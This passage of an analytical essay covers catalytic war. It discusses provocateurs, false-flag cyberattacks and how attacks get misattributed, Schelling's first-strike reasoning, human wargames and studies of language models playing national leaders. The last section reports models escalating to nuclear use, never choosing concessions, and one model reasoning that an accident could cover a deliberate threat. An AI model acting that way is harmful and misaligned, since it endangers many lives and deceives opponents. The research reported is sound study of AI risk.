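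C is an extremist who knows the mind of A's leader, perhaps because he works in A's intelligence service. He wants A to be aggressive and would prefer B to stay peaceful. Before the leaders choose, he can make a public provocation, which affects events as follows:

1. If A's leader would be aggressive anyway, or peaceful whatever happened, a provocation would only make B more hostile. C stays quiet.
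2. If A's leader is wavering, peaceful when left alone but aggressive when frightened, C provokes.
3. B's leader understands how C chooses. He takes the provocation as a sign that A is about to turn aggressive, and becomes aggressive himself unless his own k is above L.
4. A's leader expects that reaction and turns aggressive out of fear, so B's prediction comes true.

As a made-up example, suppose m is 20, L is 60, and each leader's k is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. Without C, each leader is aggressive if his k is below about 33, so both are aggressive 11 per cent of the time. C provokes if the k of A's leader is between about 34 and 44. A leader in that range would have stayed peaceful without C, but now he is certain to be aggressive, and B has a 60 per cent chance of being aggressive too.

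C does some harm even when he stays quiet. B's leader then knows that A's leader is not one of those waverers, who would have been peaceful without C, and this raises the chance that B's leader is aggressive from 33 to 35 per cent. Baliga and Sjöström compare this with the dog that did not bark in the Sherlock Holmes story. Overall, the chance that both sides are aggressive rises from 11 to 18 per cent, and the chance that both are peaceful falls from 44 to 36 per cent. Both leaders are worse off whatever their k, including hawks in A who share C's preferences.

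The historian David Fromkin argued in 1975 that terrorists win only if their victims respond as the terrorists want, and that victims can always refuse. Baliga and Sjöström reply that a leader who refuses alone does worse, because he stays peaceful while expecting his rival to be aggressive. A mutual promise of calm is hard to believe, since each leader wants the other to back down whatever he plans to do himself. Voters may also punish a leader who looks weak, as they punished Jimmy Carter in 1980 over the American hostages in Iran. If B's leader gains more than L − m (40 in the example) in popularity by hitting back, then under some further technical conditions the model has no peaceful outcome for wavering leaders.

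The result depends on fear being stronger than temptation. If m is larger than L, a leader who expects aggression backs down, and C cannot provoke a conflict. C also needs good information. If he guesses wrong in a quiet period, B may turn aggressive while A stays peaceful, the outcome C likes least. An ill-informed provocateur does better when tensions are already high. This is consistent with Kallenborn and Ackerman's view of timing. The model is theoretical, so it shows that open provocation can be rational but not how often anyone tries it.

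### The Lavon affair

Provocateurs seldom record their motives, but Israel's 1954 bombings in Egypt are an exception. Britain had agreed to remove its 80,000 troops from the country, and Israeli officials thought their departure was dangerous. Ginsburg's *New revelations in Lavon Affair raise more questions than they answer* quotes what the army chief, Moshe Dayan, told his General Staff that November, after the plan had failed. Dayan, who had opposed the plan, said its goal was to interfere with the withdrawal through attacks that would look Egyptian and "create tension between the Egyptians and the English". He mentioned tension, not war, and tension might have been enough to keep the troops there.

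According to *The Lavon affair*, an account by the Israeli military's archive, the targets included cinemas, libraries and American educational centres, and the bombs were set to go off hours after closing time. The plan was to blame the Muslim Brotherhood, Communists or "local nationalists". The agents, Egyptian Jews whom Israel had trained, burned a post office in Alexandria on 2 July. They had prepared five simultaneous attacks for 23 July, but a device caught fire in one man's pocket outside a cinema. The police searched his flat and soon caught nearly the whole cell, and Egypt hanged two of its members.

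The plot failed completely. The last British troops left in June 1956, as agreed, and Egypt discovered that Israel was responsible. Yet neither Britain nor the United States used force against Israel. The main consequences were punishment for the agents and damaged careers in Israel. When the victims are friendly to C, discovery may harm C less than Kahn assumed.

*The Lavon Affair* (Weiss, 2013) traces a chain of events from the trial to an Israeli raid that killed 39 Egyptians in Gaza, then to an Egyptian arms deal with the Soviet Union, the loss of Western money for the Aswan Dam, and Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal. Israel, France and Britain then invaded Egypt, and France later expanded the nuclear help that eventually gave Israel the bomb. Each step had other causes, so the bombings were only partly responsible. Still, the planners had wanted British troops to stay in Egypt,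 and could hardly have foreseen that the troops would leave and return as invaders within months.

Nobody has established who gave the order. Binyamin Gibli, the head of military intelligence, said that the defence minister, Pinhas Lavon, had given it verbally. Lavon denied it, and an official inquiry could not settle the matter. The prime minister, Moshe Sharett, had not been told. His predecessor, David Ben-Gurion, complained that Lavon had no right to decide a political question on his own. The inequality assumes that whoever weighs the risks also bears them, but a minister or a colonel can take risks that fall on the whole country.

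### The attacks on India in 2001 and 2008

After the September 11 attacks, Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, sent troops to the Afghan border and tried to suppress militants at home. In December 2001, gunmen attacked the Indian Parliament. India blamed two militant groups based in Pakistan, Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed, while Pakistan denied any part in the attack. India mobilised for war, and Musharraf moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. In November 2008, gunmen from Lashkar-e-Taiba killed more than 160 people in Mumbai, when Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, wanted better relations with India.

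Baliga and Sjöström see both attacks as provocations by militants sponsored by the ISI, Pakistan's military intelligence service. In their reading, the militants saw India as an implacable enemy, and conflict with India also relieved the pressure on them at home. The timing fits the model, since both of Pakistan's leaders were preoccupied and might have been frightened into a harder line. After Mumbai, Indian officials thought Pakistan's civilian government was innocent and distinguished it clearly from the ISI. Tensions rose anyway, as the model predicts for a provocation by a known third party.

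The attackers' aims remain disputed. Some analysts think the ISI wanted to make holding Kashmir so costly that India would give it up. If so, the violence was meant to coerce India, and any crisis with Pakistan was a side effect. In Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* (2012), an article about the model, Baliga argues that provocateurs want to draw their enemy into a bigger fight that then forces it out, and do not expect it to withdraw after one "puny attack". David Headley, who scouted targets in Mumbai, told Indian investigators that Lashkar was losing fighters to groups at war in Afghanistan and needed a spectacular attack to keep them.

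The model is also hard to test on these cases. Baliga and Sjöström argue that the ISI had no need to provoke India before the Kargil war of 1999, because Pakistan's army already intended to attack. Kellogg Insight overstates this point by saying there was no terrorist activity before the war, since militants fought in Indian Kashmir throughout the 1990s. The ISI's role is also uncertain, and if Pakistan's leaders approved the attacks, there was no third party.

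India and Pakistan did not go to war after either attack. If the militants in 2001 wanted relief from the Pakistani army, they did not need a war, because the mobilisation alone drew troops away from the Afghan border.

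## How an attack gets blamed on the wrong state

Unless C provokes the rivals openly, its plan works only if A's leaders blame B for something B did not do. How easily they make that mistake depends on the weapon and on what they already believe about B. In 2010 William Lynn, the US deputy secretary of defence, said that a missile comes with a "return address" and a computer virus generally does not. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) opens with his remark and asks how a state can deter attacks when it cannot be sure who carried them out.

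### Missiles, smuggled bombs and computer code

Satellites can detect a missile launch by the heat of the rocket motor, so C could not hide where its missile took off by copying the design of B's. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, consider the source of a massive nuclear strike easy to establish. C would probably fire one missile rather than hundreds, but satellites could still see the launch point. C's best chance of getting B blamed would still be to fire from a submarine, as in the Polaris era. Only a handful of states have submarines that carry nuclear missiles, so A's analysts would have few suspects, but B might well be the main one.

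A smuggled bomb has no launch to detect, so investigators have to start from the debris. In nuclear forensics, analysts measure the proportions of different isotopes (atoms of the same element with different masses) in nuclear material to find out where it came from. They can tell whether a bomb used uranium or plutonium, and something about how its makers produced the fuel. Then they compare the results with other countries' material, which they can do only if their government has a sample or record of it.

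C cannot change the composition of its bomb after the explosion, but it could build the bomb from material stolen from B. The laboratory would then correctly trace the material to B, but A's leaders would be wrong to conclude that B's government had sent the bomb.

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), three researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that because of launch-detection satellites and nuclear forensics, nobody could expect to attack the United States with nuclear weapons and get away with it. They think AI might change that. Their argument is about deterrence, which works if an attacker expects to be caught eventually. To avoid a catalytic war, the attacked country's leaders need to know who was responsible before they retaliate. They may have only hours, and analysing debris is likely to take days or longer.

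The evidence left by a cyberattack includes the choice of targets, the location of the servers and the style of the code. Edwards and colleagues point out that people can copy, alter, create or delete digital records, unlike the physical traces of a nuclear explosion. C can therefore fake any single clue fairly easily. Faking all of them together is much harder, because C's targets, habits and equipment must fit what A knows about B, and C does not know how much A knows. Edwards and colleagues judge that disguising an attack completely is about as hard as guaranteeing that the digital evidence is genuine.

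Even an accurate trace may lead only to a building. Investigators then have to decide whether the people inside work for a government, and whether their superiors approved the attack. In 2007 a flood of traffic disrupted Estonia's internet, and Estonians at first blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. A court eventually fined an Estonian citizen of Russian ethnicity. A government that keeps secret how it identified an attacker may also struggle to convince others. When the United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, many security experts doubted the claim until the FBI released more evidence.

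### How sure should A be?

Suppose A has suffered an anonymous attack. Before examining any evidence, A's analysts think B is 20 times as likely to be responsible as a third party (an illustrative figure). Odds of 20 to 1 equal a probability of 20/21, or just over 95 per cent. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) uses "almost certainly" for a probability of 95 per cent or more. By that standard, A's leaders would already be almost certain that B was responsible.

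By Bayes' rule, each clue changes the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the clue if B did it ÷ chance of the clue if a third party did it)

Suppose investigators find code that B's hackers have used before. They would expect to find it if B carried out the attack, but a third party trying to frame B would plant the same code. If the code is equally likely in both cases, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 20 to 1. Any number of similar clues would also leave the odds unchanged.

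They might then find a clue that C did not forge, such as a payment that makes little sense if B was behind the attack. If such a clue is ten times as likely when a third party is responsible as when B is, the odds that B is guilty fall to 2 to 1, or a probability of 67 per cent. A second, independent clue of the same strength would reduce the probability to 17 per cent. Two reports that rely on the same informant would count as one clue.

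Forgeries are most effective against analysts who forget that evidence can be forged. Suppose A's analysts start with odds of 20 to 1 that B was responsible. If they treat the familiar code as ten times more likely to appear in an attack by B than in one by somebody else, the odds rise to 200 to 1, or 99.5 per cent. But a forged clue can be too obvious. If B's hackers usually hide their tracks and would leave such a clue only 20 per cent of the time, while a framer would leave it 80 per cent of the time, then finding it should lower the original odds to 5 to 1.

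How much A's leaders suspected B before the attack matters as much as the evidence they find afterward. In a crisis, B has a motive to attack and A's leaders expect it to, so they start out more suspicious of B.

| Situation | Starting odds against B | Before any clues | After clues that fit both stories | After one clue ten times likelier under a third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet year | 2 to 1 | 67% | 67% | 17% |
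| Tense period | 20 to 1 | 95% | 95% | 67% |
| Severe crisis | 100 to 1 | 99% | 99% | 91% |

The clue that would nearly clear B in a quiet year does little to clear it in a severe crisis, so C can benefit from A's suspicion of B without forging any evidence. A's leaders have reason to be more suspicious, since B really is more likely to attack during a crisis, but a crisis is also C's best opportunity. If the crisis makes B five times as likely to attack and C five times as likely to try a provocation, the odds that B rather than C was responsible should not change. A's leaders would misjudge those odds if they considered only the increased likelihood of an attack by B.

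An attack can be blamed on the wrong state even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. Baliga and colleagues recount that in 1998, the United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq when the Defense Department found that intruders were taking sensitive data from its computers. The attacks seemed to come from Abu Dhabi. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

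### Hiding behind an aggressive state

So far the starting odds have been a given. In the model that Baliga and colleagues built, they depend on how often each potential attacker chooses to attack. One defender faces several potential attackers, at most one of which gets an opportunity at a time. The defender then receives a signal, meaning all the evidence it has, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom. It can make three kinds of mistake:

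- **False alarm.** It perceives an attack that did not happen. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database, which was really a test by hackers whom the party's Michigan branch had hired.
- **Detection failure.** It misses a real attack. For more than a year Iranian engineers blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage for damage that the Stuxnet worm was doing to their centrifuges.
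- **Misidentification.** It blames the wrong attacker, as the Americans did in 1998.

The defender retaliates against a suspect if the probability of guilt is above 1 − y, where y is the benefit of punishing a guilty party divided by the loss from punishing an innocent one. If y is a quarter, the defender must be more than 75 per cent sure. At that threshold, the clue in the Bayesian example would stop A from retaliating in the tense period, when A's confidence falls to 67 per cent, but not in the severe crisis.

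If B becomes more aggressive, the defender has more reason to suspect B after any attack and less reason to suspect anyone else. The other states know this, so they expect less retaliation and attack more often too. The increase in attacks is limited because suspicion depends on how often each state attacks compared with the others. If every state attacked twice as often, each would be at least as suspect as before. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model always has a single outcome.

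A government therefore cannot safely concentrate on its worst enemies. If it blamed them for everything, lesser enemies could attack with impunity. On these grounds, Baliga and colleagues criticise the 2018 US defence strategy for concentrating on China and Russia.

Baliga and colleagues also consider what happens if one attacker can imitate the others. Other things being equal, it imitates those that are more aggressive, easier to imitate, easier to detect or easier to identify. A state that is easy to identify is worth imitating because its own attacks reliably carry its signature, so a defender that finds the signature has good reason to believe it. The researchers think this helps to explain why the United States has been reluctant to retaliate for cyberattacks that it traces to China. Other hackers are tempted to work through Chinese computers because of China's reputation, which also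 gives Chinese hackers an excuse.

### When better detection backfires

In Baliga and colleagues' model, reducing false alarms always improves deterrence, and so does detecting more attacks if the new evidence always identifies the attacker. But other improvements in detection or attribution can make attacks more frequent. In one invented example, Iran is the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers, and Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked.

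1. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks. When an attack looks Israeli, there is a 76 per cent chance that it is, which is just enough for Iran to retaliate. Attacks that look Saudi are always Saudi, and Iran retaliates against those too. Israel uses 80 per cent of its opportunities to attack, and Saudi Arabia uses 50 per cent.
2. Iran's sensors improve, and it now detects every Israeli attack. But the ones it used to miss look Saudi. When an attack looks Saudi, the chance that it really is falls to 38 per cent, so Iran stops retaliating.
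3. Saudi Arabia has nothing to fear any more and attacks at every opportunity. Some of its attacks look Israeli, so the chance that an Israeli-looking attack is genuine falls to 62 per cent. Iran stops retaliating against Israel as well.
4. Israel now attacks at every opportunity too.

Very good evidence can also make an attack more likely. Suppose the United States discovers a snippet of code that only North Koreans use, but can find it in only a quarter of North Korean attacks. When an attack seems to come from North Korean servers but the snippet is missing, American officials now wonder whether it is a false alarm, so they retaliate less often. In this example, the chance that North Korea attacks rises from 25 to 33 per cent.

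Both results concern deterrence, but a change that weakens deterrence may still make a catalytic war less likely. Before Iran's sensors improve, Saudi Arabia carries out about a quarter of the attacks for which Iran punishes Israel. Afterwards, Iran suffers more attacks but never punishes the wrong country.

C also differs from the attackers in the model, who want only to avoid punishment and do not care who else suffers it. C attacks in order to make A retaliate against B, so it has a stronger motive to plant evidence and less freedom in choosing whom to frame. In the model, the defender also knows who all the potential attackers are. A's leaders may never have considered C a possible attacker, and in that case evidence cannot make them suspect it.

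### Choosing whether to blame

A government may know who attacked it and say nothing. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, Syria did not immediately acknowledge the attack, let alone blame Israel. Edwards and colleagues explain this with what they call the blame game. They call an attacker vulnerable if blame would hurt it. An attacker might not be vulnerable because the evidence is weak or because the victim has no suitable way to retaliate. Syria could do little to Israel, and accusing it without acting would have made Syria look weak.

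A victim that cannot tell whether its suspect is vulnerable has to rely on an estimate, v, of the probability that it is. Blaming makes sense if

v > (w − n) / (g + w)

where g is the gain from blaming a vulnerable attacker, w is the cost of blaming one that is not vulnerable, and n is the cost of doing nothing. As an illustration, suppose g and w are both 10 and n is 2. The victim should then blame its suspect if v is above 40 per cent. If angry voters raise the cost of doing nothing to 8, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. So public anger after an attack can lead a government to accuse B on much weaker grounds, even though the evidence has not changed.

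Edwards and colleagues use the game to ask when a third party or an accident could end a peace between two states. If the victim wrongly blames its rival, the rival becomes a victim too and has to decide how to respond. Peace can break down if the conditions hold for the victim to blame its rival and then for the rival to attack the victim. They discuss this only briefly and do not estimate how often both sets of conditions would hold.

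They find that unequal skill at attribution is dangerous. A state that cannot tell who is attacking it is likely to become a target, and may decide to attack first because it has little to lose. Peace could be more stable if both sides got better at attribution. For a single victim, though, better attribution seldom prevents attacks. An attacker that is not vulnerable to blame will attack whether or not the victim can identify it.

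Sometimes a government blames a state or group for attacks it knows someone else carried out. In 2008, after the militant group Islamic Jihad fired rockets at Israel from Gaza, Israel warned Hamas, which governed the territory, that it would hold Hamas accountable for every attack from there. Edwards and colleagues consider this a sensible threat, because Hamas could restrain the other group and usually did. But such a policy also makes provocation easier. If A holds B responsible for every attack from B's territory, C only has to attack from there and does not need to forge anything.

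### The record of cyber false flags

On 8 April 2015, hackers took the French television network TV5Monde off the air and filled its website and social media accounts with jihadist propaganda. They called themselves the Cyber Caliphate and claimed to support Islamic State, which was plausible because France was already at war with the group in Iraq. According to an AFP report in SecurityWeek, the network took 18 hours to resume full operations, and French authorities said the attack was probably a "terrorist act".

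The deception worked for about two months. By June, according to a judicial source cited in The Moscow Times' *France Probing Russian Involvement After TV Channel Hacked*, Islamist militants were no longer the main lead. Investigators now suspected APT28, a group of Russian hackers. One clue was that the website that had published information about the attack shared hosting with equipment the group used. Britain publicly blamed Russia in October 2018. France did not do so until April 2025, when the French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* named the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, as responsible. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of TV5 Monde*, the motive for posing as Islamic State is unknown.

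On 9 February 2018, a program called Olympic Destroyer wiped data from computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It contained a hidden record of the software tools used to build it, which exactly matched a record in programs by Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. Securelist, the research blog of the security company Kaspersky, dates the discovery of the match to 13 February and says it seemed "too good to be true". Kaspersky's March press release, *The Olympic False Flag*, gives a slightly different account, in which the researchers first concluded that Lazarus was responsible and then changed their minds.

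The forgery failed because the record listed older tools than those used to build the rest of the program. Soon after the attack, the attackers also released another version, apparently in a hurry, that lacked the forged record. North Korea's supposed motive was weak too, since it had sent a team to the Games. Russia had a stronger motive because its athletes could not compete under their own flag after a doping scandal.

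The attackers may have confused investigators more than they convinced them. The program also resembled the work of Chinese hackers, and on 14 February Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) suggested that this mixture might be a sign of a false flag. Lazarus was therefore a doubtful suspect within five days of the attack, and Kaspersky exposed the forgery within about a month. Formal accusations did not come until October 2020, when the United States charged six GRU officers with hacking that included the Olympic attack, and the UK government said that the GRU had tried to pass as North Korean and Chinese hackers.

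The third operation involved Turla, a group that many researchers associate with Russia. Turla broke into the systems of Iranian hackers, copied their tools and used their servers to reach new victims, mostly in the Middle East. CISA's *NSA and NCSC Release Joint Advisory on Turla Group Activity* (2019) identifies the Iranian hackers as APT34, or OilRig, citing the security company Symantec. In a joint advisory that October, the NSA (2019) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that the Iranians almost certainly did not know what Turla was doing.

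Investigators worked this out by comparing victims. On some computers, an address linked to the Iranians had installed the spying program, and equipment linked to Turla had later used it. Turla had also searched more than 3,500 internet addresses for Iranian back doors, which the Iranians would not have needed to do. The NCSC had described Turla's use of the tools in late 2017 and early 2018 without tracing them to Iran, so the public did not learn their origin for well over a year.

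It is less clear that Turla meant to frame anyone. Baliga and colleagues treat the operation as an attempt to hide behind Iran's reputation, but the NSA describes it as a way to collect intelligence. Iran's tools gave Turla access to computers it wanted to spy on, so it would have had reason to use them even if they offered no disguise. The advisory does not report that any victim blamed Iran.

None of these operations seems to have been meant to start a war, and none did. They are still the best available evidence of how long a false flag can survive a serious investigation. Even the quickest exposure took days, which is longer than A's leaders might have after a nuclear explosion, though investigators would put far more effort into a nuclear attack than into a hacked television station. The record is also biased. It comes mostly from Western agencies and security companies, and it omits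 every deception that worked, because researchers would still attribute those attacks to the state that the hackers framed.

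## When a wrong accusation leads to war

Even if A's leaders blame B, C gets its war only if they respond with force. They can instead protest, impose sanctions, call for an investigation or do nothing, and governments usually choose a response of this kind.

Schelling wrote about that choice in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in September 1960. He argued that decisions cause war and "accidents do not cause war", so the remedy must restrain decisions as well as prevent accidents.

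A frightened leader may strike first because he compares the war he would start with a worse one that he thinks the enemy is about to start, rather than with peace, as a calm leader would. Striking then looks like the cautious choice. Schelling thought this could happen only if striking first brought an enormous advantage and each side knew that the other had noticed it too.

### The cost of waiting

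Schelling made the argument in words, but a simple threshold captures most of it. Let S be what A loses if it strikes now, which starts a war whether or not B was planning one. Let D be what A loses if it waits and B then carries out a full attack. If A waits and no attack comes, assume that it loses nothing. If p is the probability that a full attack is under way, waiting costs pD on average, and A does better to strike when

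p > S/D.

The numbers below are illustrative.

| Situation | S | D | Threshold | Choice at p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's forces are exposed | 80 | 100 | 80% | Strike |
| A's forces are survivable | 80 | 82 | about 98% | Wait |
| Exposed forces, and the enemy is twice as destructive | 160 | 200 | 80% | Strike |
| Exposed forces, but A's strike would cripple B's reply | 50 | 100 | 50% | Strike |

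When A is 90 per cent sure and its forces are exposed, it expects to lose 90 by waiting and 80 by striking, so it strikes. If its forces are survivable, it expects to lose about 74 by waiting, so it waits on the same evidence. If D is no larger than S, A has no reason to strike first, however sure it is.

The third row illustrates a dilemma that Schelling saw in deterrence. A more destructive enemy makes both striking and waiting look worse. If the harm from each doubles, the threshold stays the same.

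If A's leaders think that war with B will probably come sooner or later, A loses something by waiting even when today's alarm is false. If that loss is w, the threshold becomes (S − w)/(D − w), so a w of 20 lowers the exposed state's threshold for striking from 80 to 75 per cent. The formula leaves out the chance that better evidence will arrive while A waits, which is a reason for patience.

Fear on one side also increases fear on the other. Suppose A's threshold is 80 per cent and, after an explosion, its leaders see a 60 per cent chance that B has begun an attack. That alone is too low for them to strike, but B might strike even if it is innocent, because it expects A to attack. If A's leaders put the chance of that at 60 per cent as well, p, the total chance of an attack by B, rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 84 per cent, and they strike. If B's forces could survive a first strike and its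 leaders can wait, the chance that an innocent B strikes out of fear might be only 10 per cent. Then p is 64 per cent, and A holds back.

For this reason Schelling distinguished forces prone to accidents from forces prone to accidental war. Bombers that patrol with nuclear weapons on board may well have more accidents than bombers on the ground. But an enemy cannot destroy them on their runways, so their owner has less need to react at once when something goes wrong.

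### What B did and what B will do next

In the formula, p is the probability that a full attack is coming, not the probability that B carried out the attack that has already happened. Suppose A's leaders are 95 per cent sure that B sent the bomb in the port, but think that if B did, there is only a 30 per cent chance it will follow with a full attack. If we ignore the chance that an innocent B panics and strikes, p is below 29 per cent, and even the state in the table most willing to attack would wait.

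A low figure like 30 per cent is reasonable after a single explosion in a port. A government planning an all-out first strike would want to destroy the enemy's missiles and bombers before anyone raised an alarm, and a bomb in a merchant ship would raise the alarm while leaving those weapons intact. An attack on A's leaders or early-warning systems would look much more like the start of a first strike. If C wants A to strike out of fear, it therefore has to do more than get B blamed.

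A's leaders might also use force simply to punish B for what they believe it has already done. Unless public anger pushes them to act quickly, they lose little by punishing B next week instead of tonight, so investigators have time to discover the mistake. Punishment can still lead to a catalytic war if B is innocent and retaliates.

Leaders who fear a coming attack have much less time. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), they have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and consider a response. Hypersonic glide weapons, which manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could cut that to less than ten. Leaders under pressure also tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and had time to discard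 them.

### Restraint in South Asia

India and Pakistan have repeatedly had to decide whether blame for an attack should lead to force. After the attack on its Parliament in December 2001, India mobilised about half a million troops. Its armoured formations took around three weeks to reach the border, and by then the United States was pressing both governments to hold back. In January Musharraf promised publicly to act against militants. The danger of war returned in May 2002, when gunmen killed more than thirty people at an army camp at Kaluchak in Jammu, many of them soldiers' wives and children. American envoys obtained another promise from Musharraf, and India began to withdraw its troops that October.

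India did not mobilise after the Mumbai attacks in 2008. Shivshankar Menon, then its foreign secretary, at first urged visible retaliation. He later wrote that the government had decided it would gain more by not attacking Pakistan.

The Mumbai crisis also included something close to an attempt at catalytic war. On 28 November, while fighting continued in the city, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, telephoned President Zardari and threatened war. The Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* reported that Pakistan responded by putting its air force on high alert for about a day. Pakistan did not launch an attack, and Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, exposed the hoax by calling Mukherjee, who said he had made no such call. *Dawn* later identified the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant imprisoned in Pakistan for his part in the murder of the American journalist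 Daniel Pearl.

India has been less patient since. It sent soldiers across the line dividing Kashmir in 2016, bombed a site inside Pakistan in 2019, and fought Pakistan for four days with missiles, drones and aircraft in May 2025. Each time it was responding to a militant attack about two weeks earlier. None of these clashes became a nuclear war, but they show that later governments did not feel bound to repeat the restraint of 2001 and 2008. In all of these crises India blamed groups with real ties to Pakistan, so they are evidence of what a government does once it has decided who is to blame, but not of how it would treat a well-made forgery.

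### The missile at Przewodów

On 15 November 2022, during a heavy Russian missile attack on Ukraine, a missile hit a grain facility in the Polish village of Przewodów, near the Ukrainian border, and killed two men. Poland belongs to NATO, whose members promise to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. The Associated Press, citing an American intelligence official, initially reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, but later withdrew the story. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, called the explosion a Russian attack on collective security. Poland raised the readiness of some military units and summoned the Russian ambassador.

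Within hours President Biden said that the missile's path made a launch from Russia unlikely. The next day Poland's president and the head of NATO said that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile.

Nobody planned the incident, but for several hours a nuclear-armed alliance had reason to blame another nuclear power for killing its citizens, which that power had not done. The incident was also about as easy to handle as one of this kind could be, because NATO was already watching the sky over Ukraine, two deaths did not suggest a coming invasion, and the alliance would lose almost nothing by waiting a day. The same governments might behave differently after an explosion that killed thousands.

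### Wargames with human players

Real crises are rare and differ from one another, so *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame to compare how 115 teams, with 580 players in total, responded to the same crisis. The players included officers, officials, academics and students, and 71 per cent were American. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally strong neighbour had taken over a disputed region. In a second, more violent scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

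The researchers varied only what teams knew about hacking. Some teams learned that the enemy had probably found a way to stop them from launching nuclear weapons. Others learned that they could do the same to the enemy. The rest learned both or neither.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, although a third put their nuclear forces on alert. In the second, 81 per cent did so and 9 per cent used nuclear weapons.

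| What the team knew | Nuclear use in the second scenario |
|---|---|
| It could disable the enemy's weapons | 21% |
| Each side could disable the other's | 11% |
| The enemy could disable its weapons | 0% |
| Neither side could | 0% |

Several players explained that they doubted their weapons would work at all. This may explain why the third row seems to contradict Schelling, since a team that may soon lose its weapons has a reason to use them. The enemy's hack made waiting more dangerous but also made striking less promising, so in the formula S rose along with D. Teams that could disable the enemy's weapons were like the table's earlier example in which a strike cripples B's reply, and a much lower probability is enough. Schneider and colleagues emphasise overconfidence. Teams with a hack knew it might not last, yet most of them used it, and about 30 per cent of the teams without one included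 one in their plans anyway.

Some of the vulnerable teams coped instead by giving junior commanders authority to launch or by planning to automate the decision. One told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons for either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. Under such an arrangement, C could trigger retaliation with a hack alone, and A's leaders would have no chance to wait for better evidence. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, a later study, puts more weight on how a country builds its command network. It argues that highly centralised networks can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while complex and entangled ones make inadvertent escalation more likely.

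Players in the game always knew who had attacked them, so the game did not test how they would handle a doubtful accusation. They also did not face a live opponent, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. One player acting as head of state reported being "overruled and impeached" by the rest of the team for pushing to use nuclear weapons. A real cabinet might find it harder to overrule or remove its leader.

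### Simulations with language models

Since 2024, researchers have also used language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, to play national leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, January 2024) describes a simulation of eight invented nations over fourteen days. In each run, one model controlled all eight nations, and each nation could choose among 27 actions, from trade agreements to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated, sometimes suddenly, even when the simulation began without a conflict.

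Nuclear attacks were rare, making up about 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions in the peaceful scenario, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never chose one. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them about 7 per cent of the time, and once explained, "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues offered the work as a proof of concept, and the models are now several generations old.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

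One of Payne's scenarios resembles what C would want A to believe. The player reads that the enemy may launch a massive nuclear strike within hours, and that whoever strikes first will probably survive. Gemini, playing against GPT-5.2, launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn. Claude, playing against Gemini, noticed that its intelligence had "significant gaps" and began by pulling its forces back, though it later escalated and won. The two models had much the same briefing but fell on opposite sides of Schelling's threshold because Claude questioned the evidence.

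Payne's games also included accidents, in which the program sometimes replaced a player's chosen nuclear action with a more violent one. Only that player knew it was unintended. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out attacks were accidents of this kind. In one case Claude reasoned that its own accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. An accident that the enemy mistakes for a deliberate act is close to what C tries to arrange, but in Payne's games the enemy was always right about who had attacked.

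The rules of the game encouraged escalation by giving territory to the side that escalated further. Deadlines also had a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a deadline.

In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the London defence institute RUSI, Leo Keay writes that the work at King's College London, where Payne teaches, is little help in understanding how real crises escalate. Keay gives an AI model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, then runs hundreds of versions of, for example, a war over Taiwan in 2030. In these simulations, a side tends to use nuclear weapons when it is about to lose a campaign, well before its survival is at stake, and their use usually stays limited. This fits Pool's view that the danger arises during smaller wars. Keay presents the simulations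 as a way to explore how a war might develop, not to predict one.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest study so far, found models to be much less aggressive than Payne's study did. It collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models across 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. The models chose to threaten nuclear use in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

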